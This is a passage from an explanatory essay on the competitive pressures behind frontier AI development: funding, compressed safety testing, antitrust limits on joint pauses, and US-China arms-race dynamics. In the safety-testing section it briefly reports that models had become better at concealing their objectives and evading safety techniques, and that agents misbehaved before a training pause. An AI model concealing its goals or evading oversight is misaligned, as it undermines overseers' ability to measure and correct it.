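So far, the leading laboratories can still raise money. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion during the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. That was a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Nvidia now says it will be more selective about investing in its own customers and backing their loans, which is likely to hurt weaker companies first. Croucher argues that tighter money would bring useful discipline, and compares the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that built those networks went bankrupt, but the networks survived and demand eventually caught up.

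A bankrupt AI company would similarly leave behind data centres that others could buy cheaply. Developers have also already ordered much of the computing power they will use in the next year or two. The sell-off therefore seems more likely to drive out weaker companies and slow construction later in the decade than to slow the leading laboratories soon. A long credit crisis could change that, because even the leaders would struggle to pay for their orders.

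### Have companies cut their safety tests short?

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

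The Financial Times relied largely on anonymous sources, and shorter testing is not necessarily worse if more of it is automated. The GPT-4o case is better evidence of commercial pressure, because OpenAI set the launch date before it had the test results. There were other signs of this pressure in the same period. METR wrote that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a safety report on the model.

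Companies may also learn less from a given amount of testing than they used to. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned as a result. To compensate, testers would need more time or much better tools.

Companies sometimes accept delays. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, but only after its agents had misbehaved, which is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause before anything had gone wrong would be.

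### Customers also pay for reliability

The profit motive can also encourage safety, because careless companies lose business. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, and they will soon leave if a model leaks their data or breaks their software. Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top", in which safer companies win customers and the others have to copy them.

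Customers react quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He points to problems with how its Fable model retains data, users' dislike of several other Claude models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers may therefore punish a company for falling behind its rivals as well as for an unreliable product. Some also punish restraint directly, as in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance.

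Customers can also only reward safety they can see. An accountant will notice if an AI system gets the figures wrong, but not if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a stranger build a biological weapon. Medicine had a similar problem because patients could not judge whether a new drug was safe. American drug makers did not have to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, a year after an untested medicine killed about 100 people.

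## Does market concentration make restraint easier or harder?

When customers cannot judge how safe a product is, its makers could agree to be careful. This should be easier in an industry with only a few leading companies, such as AI. But a few companies can also race each other hard, and competition law may forbid them from agreeing to slow down.

### When does a monopolist innovate?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a company earns 60 a year from an old technology and would earn 100 if it owned the new one as well. Inventing the new technology would raise its profits by 40. A newcomer selling the new technology against the old one might earn only 50, but it has no existing profits to lose, so the whole 50 is a gain and it has more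 reason to invent.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to develop an invention first if it expects the newcomer to succeed otherwise. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 if it got there first, but if the newcomer did, the monopolist would earn 30 and the newcomer 50. Getting there first is then worth 70 to the monopolist and only 50 to the newcomer. The monopolist will outspend the newcomer, and may even patent the invention and leave it unused. The same is true whenever one company with both technologies would earn more than two competitors combined (here, 100 against 80).

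Their result assumes that the monopolist is sure to win if it spends enough. Jennifer Reinganum pointed out in 1983 that the outcome of research is usually uncertain, and that a monopolist keeps collecting its old profits until someone succeeds. If the invention would make the old product worthless, the newcomer will therefore try harder than the monopolist.

Google's behaviour fits Arrow's argument at first and Gilbert and Newbery's later. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, which it kept from the public partly because it made things up. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might replace. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competitor within ten weeks.

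### Why level rivals try hardest

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors studied 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

In their explanation, the curve depends on whether firms are level with each other. Suppose a firm one step ahead of its rival earns 50 and the rival earns nothing. If competition is gentle, two level firms earn 20 each, so pulling ahead is worth 30. If competition is fierce, level firms cut prices until they earn only 5 each, so pulling ahead is worth 45. Fierce competition therefore makes level firms work harder to pull ahead, but it makes a firm that has fallen behind work less hard to catch up,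 because catching up is worth only 5 instead of 20.

When competition is weak, firms with similar technology have little reason to innovate to get ahead of each other, so most industries stay evenly matched, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, some firms soon take the lead, and more competition mainly discourages those behind from innovating. This inverted-U relationship may not hold everywhere. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data.

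The frontier of AI looks most like a market of evenly matched firms in fierce competition, because the leaders are close together and customers can easily leave. Arrow's argument that existing profits discourage innovation applies only weakly to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little except AI and so have few older profits to protect. Google has more. Concentration would slow this race if it left one company securely in front. If it only removed the weaker companies, the remaining ones might race harder, as in Tullock's model.

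### Where the supply chain is narrow

AI developers depend on a chain of suppliers. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) finds "chokepoints and near monopolies at each layer" and concludes that only the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to the whole chain. The 2025 market shares below come from the research firms TrendForce (chip manufacture) and Synergy (cloud computing), and from Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power (AI chips).

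| Layer | Leading companies | Are they racing each other? | Could they serve as a point of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only seller of the most advanced type | No | Yes, but slowly |
| Advanced chip manufacture | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking | Samsung and Intel are well behind | Yes |
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 60% of AI computing power | Increasingly, with Google, Amazon and AMD | Yes, while chips are few enough to track |
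| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 63% together | Yes | Partly, because they also back developers |
| Frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Yes, very closely | Only if they stop together |

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. It sells about fifty a year to a handful of chipmakers, so a government could keep track of every one. But the machines already in factories would keep working for years after sales stopped. China is also trying to build its own machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had a prototype.

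TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design, so it knows who is ordering them and how many, and it could limit supply. Nvidia could too, and in one sense its high prices already do. Production uses only about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, so customers pay roughly four times what the chips cost to make, which acts like a tax on computing power. However, Nvidia invests some of the profit in AI companies, which then buy more chips.

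Cloud companies can see when a customer uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but conflicts of interest would make them poor monitors. Google trains frontier models, Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

The best points of control are therefore early in the supply chain, where one or two companies dominate and don't race each other much. But those companies earn more when AI grows faster, so they are unlikely to slow it unless a government makes them, as the American and Dutch governments already do with export controls.

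### Can a few companies agree more easily?

Restraint is easier in a small group of companies because fewer pairs have to trust each other (three pairs among three companies, 45 among ten) and cheating is easier to notice. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, tested the effect of group size by having people play companies deciding how much to produce. Pairs sometimes held back output and shared the higher profits, but groups of four or five did not. Frontier AI has about three leading companies, which puts it near the boundary between the group sizes that sometimes achieved restraint and those that did not.

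The leading American developers have already cooperated on other matters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April they were sharing information about attempts to copy their models, through an industry group they had founded with Microsoft. This shows that they can work together against a common threat, but it is weak evidence that they could slow down together, because preventing copying protects each company's lead and doesn't require any of them to slow down.

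Concentration also raises the stakes, because with fewer companies, each can expect to win more and would lose more by keeping an agreement that another breaks. A few rich companies can also organise politically more easily than the public can, and may use their influence to resist limits or to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Dario Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company.

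### What happens to those who do not slow down?

An agreement among the leaders would leave out many smaller developers, including those that publish cheap open-weight models. Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly come close to the best proprietary ones within months. Each time the leaders slow down, these developers get a chance to catch up.

If open-weight models kept improving during a pause, the leaders would lose money even before anyone overtook them. Suppose a customer values a leading model's work at 100 and that of a free open-weight model at 70. The leader can charge at most 30 more than the free model costs to run. If the open model improves to 85 during the pause, that margin falls to 15. Some customers would also move to open models, whose safeguards anyone with the weights can remove.

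How long the leaders can hold back before others catch up depends on the size of their lead and how much they slow down. Suppose they are six months ahead of developers who keep up their present pace. Stopping completely would use up that lead in six months, while slowing down by a fifth would use it up in 30 months.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the followers make progress. Copying can bring them level with the leaders but not ahead of them. Suppose that half of their progress comes from copying, and that the leaders stop for a year. If the followers draw level after six months and then continue at half speed, the best available AI advances by three months' worth of progress that year instead of twelve. A pause by the leaders could therefore slow AI as a whole even if nobody else joined. But the leaders would still lose their position, possibly to less cautious companies.

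This is one reason why the number of leading companies can be a poor guide to how easy restraint would be. There may be few enough of them to reach an agreement, but how much they would lose by honoring it depends on companies outside it.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

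The main American obstacle to a joint pause is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to limit output, because competitors who produce less can usually charge more. A joint pause has the same form, since the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products.

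A court might still apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 in a case about televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between its teams. AI companies could argue that their case is also unusual, but they can make AI models without agreeing to slow down.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different, since its worst risks fall on people who never bought anything from AI companies.

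The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities in one company's model. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because the companies have no agreement. A contract between them carries the greatest risk. The risk falls between these two if each company separately hires the same auditor to run the tests and order the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend than a contract, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

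Companies need commitments, inspections and penalties to trust each other to pause. These also make a pause legally dangerous, because a court would look for them as evidence of an agreement. Exchanging information can also be risky. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes, the US Department of Justice has argued that competitors can break the law by sharing information without agreeing on prices, and even by sharing only aggregated figures.

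Private citizens can sue as well. On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

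The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

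Plaintiffs still have to prove that companies agreed to slow down. Companies may lawfully make the same decision independently, and they may work together on safety without promising to delay anything. But American courts triple the damages in antitrust cases and can make one defendant pay the whole sum, so even a weak case may make a company's lawyers wary.

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The case shows why regulators distrust joint slowdowns, since the companies held back a technology that would have made the air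 cleaner.

### What companies can do together now

Any company can legally slow down on its own. Companies can also jointly ask the government to slow them all down, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would reduce competition.

Shared safety research is usually lawful too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concludes that joint work between AI laboratories can benefit consumers if the laboratories follow the right procedures. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government of their project cannot be made to pay triple damages. But the Act generally does not protect agreements to limit the research each company does on its own, which a pause would require.

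Standards are easier to defend when any company can help write them and adoption is voluntary. For example, competitors could agree on how to test a model for hacking abilities, then each decide what to do about a bad result. European competition rules favour such open standards. The rules also automatically protect some joint research, but only if the competitors' combined market share is 25% or less and they don't agree to limit output.

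An agreement outside these protections can still be lawful in Europe if it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. An AI pause could be hard to justify under the first condition unless regulators count safer development as progress.

Lawyers disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead agrees that some of this work would survive a court challenge, but thinks the prospect of years in court discourages companies from trying. American officials can reduce the uncertainty by reviewing a plan in advance, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

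For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a joint slowdown. Most of those it quoted opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted official guidance instead. One objected that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The Chamber did not name the experts or publish a count, so their answers are better read as a range of arguments than as a survey.

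### What an exemption would need

A useful exemption would have to say which companies it covered, what would trigger a slowdown and when it would end. It would have to bar discussion of prices, customers and pay, and let new companies join on equal terms. To remove the risk of lawsuits, it would also have to override state competition laws and block private claims. It could not bind the European Commission, so companies that sell in Europe would need separate approval there.

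American law has antitrust exemptions that could serve as models. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested copying the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by protecting companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

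Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, beyond the narrow waiver Amodei described. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

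Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, and he feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out. This objection is stronger against costly licensing rules than against a slowdown of the leading companies, which would give challengers time to catch up. But if the leaders could also decide who had to slow down, they could hold back their challengers too.

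Felstead thinks the simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so it needs no exemption. Unlike an exemption, a law can also bind companies that would not have joined a voluntary agreement. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

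## How do national security fears drive technology races?

A country's laws can slow all of its own AI developers but not a rival's, so governments worry about what the rival would do in the meantime. This fear can start a race even between states that only want to be safe.

### The security dilemma

No higher authority protects states from each other, so each gathers power in case another attacks. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. The political scientist John Herz named this the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950).

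Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses Britain's navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its imports, but the same ships could cut off any other country's trade. When Germany built a fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that it could open the way for an invasion of Britain, while no British naval victory could lead to the capture of Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because the British forgot that they could seize German colonies and shipping at any time.

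Good intentions do not solve the problem, because leaders change their minds or lose power while the weapons remain. A state therefore has to plan for what its rival could do later. Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did. It recommended building but, as Jervis points out, left out the possibility that neither would build.

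Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two questions. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state can restore its safety with $50 million, and if the rival feels threatened by that, it needs only $25 million to respond. Each response is smaller than the last, so the race dies out. If defence instead costs $1.50 for each dollar of attack, the same $100 million leads to a response of $150 million and then one of $225 million. An advantage for attack also rewards whoever strikes first, which leaves little time for talks in a crisis.

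The other question is whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so a rival might not know whether a large force is meant for deterrence or a surprise attack. Submarine-based missiles can be used to retaliate against cities but cannot easily destroy the other side's submarines. If both sides relied on submarine-based missiles, each could build as many as it wanted without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Jervis combines the two questions in a table.

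| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all sides may be able to feel safe |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | Safest |

### Where AI belongs in the table

AI belongs in the top row, because the same system can serve defence and attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have found and exploited those flaws. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe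 argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that reveal so much.

It is harder to say whether AI favors attack or defense. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival can use decoys, move its weapons around and keep them off computer networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right, conquering a nuclear power will remain too dangerous, however good the attacker's AI is. Attackers may have more of an advantage in cyberwarfare, where a state that gets a new model first can exploit flaws before others repair them. But a cyberattack that leaves the victim's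 nuclear forces intact does not threaten its survival in the same way.

This puts AI in the top right of the table for now, with a real dilemma but no great advantage in striking first. However, leaders act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought that attack had the advantage, so they raced to mobilise their armies. Trenches and machine guns then gave the advantage to defenders. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest part of his table if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. A government could make the same mistake by wrongly believing that a rival's AI was about to disarm it.

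Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but states in a close race have good reasons to keep secrets.

### Why being ahead matters

A state that fears its rival cares about how far ahead it is, as well as how capable it is. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this with a simple formula:

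U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

U is how well off the country considers itself, and ψ (psi) is how much it minds its rival's progress. The country cares only about its own AI if ψ is 0, while at 1 an advance by its rival hurts as much as an equal advance of its own helps. Jervis's account suggests that ψ will be higher between states with very different values, because each has more to lose from being dominated by the other.

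Suppose ψ is 1 for two countries and each can advance by 10. If both advance, neither is better off, and both face any dangers the new AI brings. But a country that stops alone loses 10, and one that advances alone gains 10, so both keep going. Catalini and colleagues conclude that such competition pushes countries to deploy AI agents faster than people can make them safe.

The formula also explains why a country might refuse a profitable sale. Suppose selling chips abroad would pay for research that adds 5 to the country's own capability, but would add 8 to its rival's. The sale is worth 5 − 8ψ, so the country should refuse if ψ is above 0.625, accepting slower progress at home to slow its rival down more.

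### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Late that year the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the US Air Force forecast 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

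American analysts had little information because the Soviet Union kept foreigners out of most of its territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Many people also mistook estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build for forecasts of how many it would build.

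Some of the people making the estimates had an interest in the answer. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study for the CIA, compares forecasts from 1960. The Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200. In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, insisted that the Air Force had acted in good faith. That may be true, since honest analysts with little evidence have to rely on assumptions, and their employer's interests can influence which assumptions seem reasonable.

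The United States responded to the Soviet successes by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Correcting the error took years because analysts had to photograph every place where missiles might be to prove that they did not exist. President Eisenhower also suspended spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite produced more usable photographs than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had sharply cut their estimates and recognised that the United States was ahead.

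The build-up continued after American leaders learned of the mistake. McNamara found soon after taking office that the missile gap was in America's favour, but Kennedy kept supporting the new Minuteman missile, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara explained in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". When both sides plan this way, each side's build-up confirms the other's fears.

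The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to treating the missile gap as typical. The United States had expected a gap for about three years, but he pointed out that it later underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. US spending on strategic forces also fell after 1961. He argued that even a government that overestimates its rival may decide that a response is not worth the cost. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* held that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The wrong estimates mattered as much as they did because an ambitious candidate, an armed service and a boastful rival all gained from them.

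### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) connects this goal with the administration's efforts to remove rules that might slow developers. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want.

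The United States has also tried to slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Anthropic wants tighter controls, to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It fears that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and repression that now require large numbers of people. It also argues that a close race discourages companies and governments from taking care, so a longer lead would make safety easier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors. But executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of computing power is slowing them down, which supports Anthropic's claim that the controls work.

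Chinese companies have found ways around these controls. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, on American chips that they could not legally import. Until recently, American law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

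Distillation also lets Chinese developers benefit from American chips, by learning from models trained on them. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, but Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that copying the abilities of a competitor's models in this way is against the law.

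In October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. The draft would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models online, and it exempts technology that is already public. These limits make it much narrower than the American controls on chips, but both governments now treat AI as something to keep from a rival.

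Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as part of the same policy. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who think American companies want others to stop while they themselves continue. The article quotes no one who disagrees, and Anthropic notes that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about AI safety. But the commentators can point to Dario Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown and also demanded stronger chip controls and action against distillation.

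Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. He combines a slowdown with holding China back because a larger lead would make that outcome less dangerous for the United States. But an American slowdown that depends on holding China back looks like containment to Beijing, so the measures that would make Americans feel safe enough to slow down also give China a reason to speed up.

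### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have taken about seven months on average to match a level of ability already reached by the best American models. The Global Times cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a difference of only 2.7% in performance between the two countries' best models.

Both figures can be right. A gap of 2.7 percentage points represents about seven months of progress if the best scores rise by 0.4 points a month, but only one month if they rise by 2.7. A measure in months is more useful to a government deciding whether it can safely pause.

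Neither figure shows how far apart the countries' best unreleased models are. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and other companies may also hold models back. The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China has kept up mainly through distillation and foreign data centres, cutting off both could put it much further behind. The effect would be smaller if it has relied more on using scarce chips efficiently.

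### Is there really a race?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race is a mistake. They argue that AI has no finish line and that leads do not last, because rivals copy each advance through published papers, distillation, hiring and espionage. Under the earlier formula, if ψ is 1 and 80% of each advance reaches the rival, a country that advances by 10 gains only 2. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. An AI lead may also last if it depends mostly on chips.

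Anthropic agrees that the race has no finish line but still wants democracies to build and keep a lead in the near term. The disagreement is about how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts.

Some observers think China has a goal other than AGI, since its AI+ Initiative concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for racing to AGI assumes a rival is racing there too, so without one the United States would have no urgent reason to hurry. Anthropic draws the opposite lesson from the same policy, because a country that uses slightly weaker AI more widely might still come out ahead. Whatever the government's priorities, several Chinese companies are plainly trying to match the best American models.

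A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI sped up its own development. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when AI makes American research five times as fast. In the seven months before China reaches the same point, the United States would make 35 months of progress at the old rate. If Chinese research then sped up by the same factor, the lead would stay at 35 months of progress at the old rate, five times its original size. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound this way, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods.

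Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would keep growing. Returns usually diminish in technology, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit further gains. They also argue that a country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival, which would risk nuclear war. A large temporary lead therefore seems more plausible than a lasting victory. Roussel and colleagues argue that racing could even be against a state's own interest, since AI that escaped control would threaten its developer as well as the rival. But a government that cannot rule out a decisive lead may keep racing in case its rival gets one.

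### How belief in a race can create one

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The stag hunt shows how this can happen. With the payoffs used earlier, each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Suppose both sides put that chance at 50%, but American officials then read a false report and lower their estimate to 20%. The United States speeds up. China sees this and speeds up too, which makes the report true, and the officials may never learn that it was false at first.

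A mistaken belief about a rival's progress in AI could also be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was. Satellites could show whether a missile site existed, but a photograph of a data centre does not show which models its owners are training or how capable those models are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that rivals may act on rumours that one of them is months away from AGI.

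As in the late 1950s, some of the people who describe the threat benefit from it. American technology lobbyists invoked the race with China when they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Like Khrushchev, AI developers may also gain by sounding further ahead than they are, in their case because it attracts investors. In China, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down". An official in Beijing who believes him has little reason to accept even a sincere American offer to slow down together.

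## What do arms-race models say about speed and safety?

Mutual fear does not always cause a runaway race, and in Jervis's example cheap defence made the race die out. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, had already worked out a general condition for this. His model reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, according to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020). It describes how the arms of two countries, x and y, change over time t:

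dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the speed at which the first country adds arms. The term ky is its reaction to its rival's arms, so a more fearful country has a larger k. The term −ax is fatigue, because the more arms a country has, the more their cost slows further arming. The constant g is grievance, which covers reasons for arming that do not depend on the rival's arms. In the other country's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

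The race settles if ab is greater than kl. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms for some outside reason. Its rival responds by adding l/b, the point at which its extra fatigue cancels its extra fear. The first country then adds k/a for each of those units, so a full round of responses multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If this ratio is below 1, the responses die out. Otherwise they never shrink, and both countries' arms grow without limit.

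Suppose two identical countries have a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.5, each country's arms, x, level off when x = 0.5x + 1, which is at 2 units. If k = l = 0.9, they level off at 10. If k = l = 1.2, each country's arms grow at a rate of 0.2x + 1, which is always positive and keeps rising. Starting from zero, with time in years, each country has about 32 units after ten years and 268 after twenty. Resolving the countries' grievances would bring arms down to zero in the two stable cases, but in the unstable case any arms they still had would keep growing.

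A third country can destabilise a race that would be stable between any two of them. If k = l = 0.6, two countries level off at 2.5 each. With three, each country reacts to both of the others, so its total reaction is 1.2 and the race escalates without limit.

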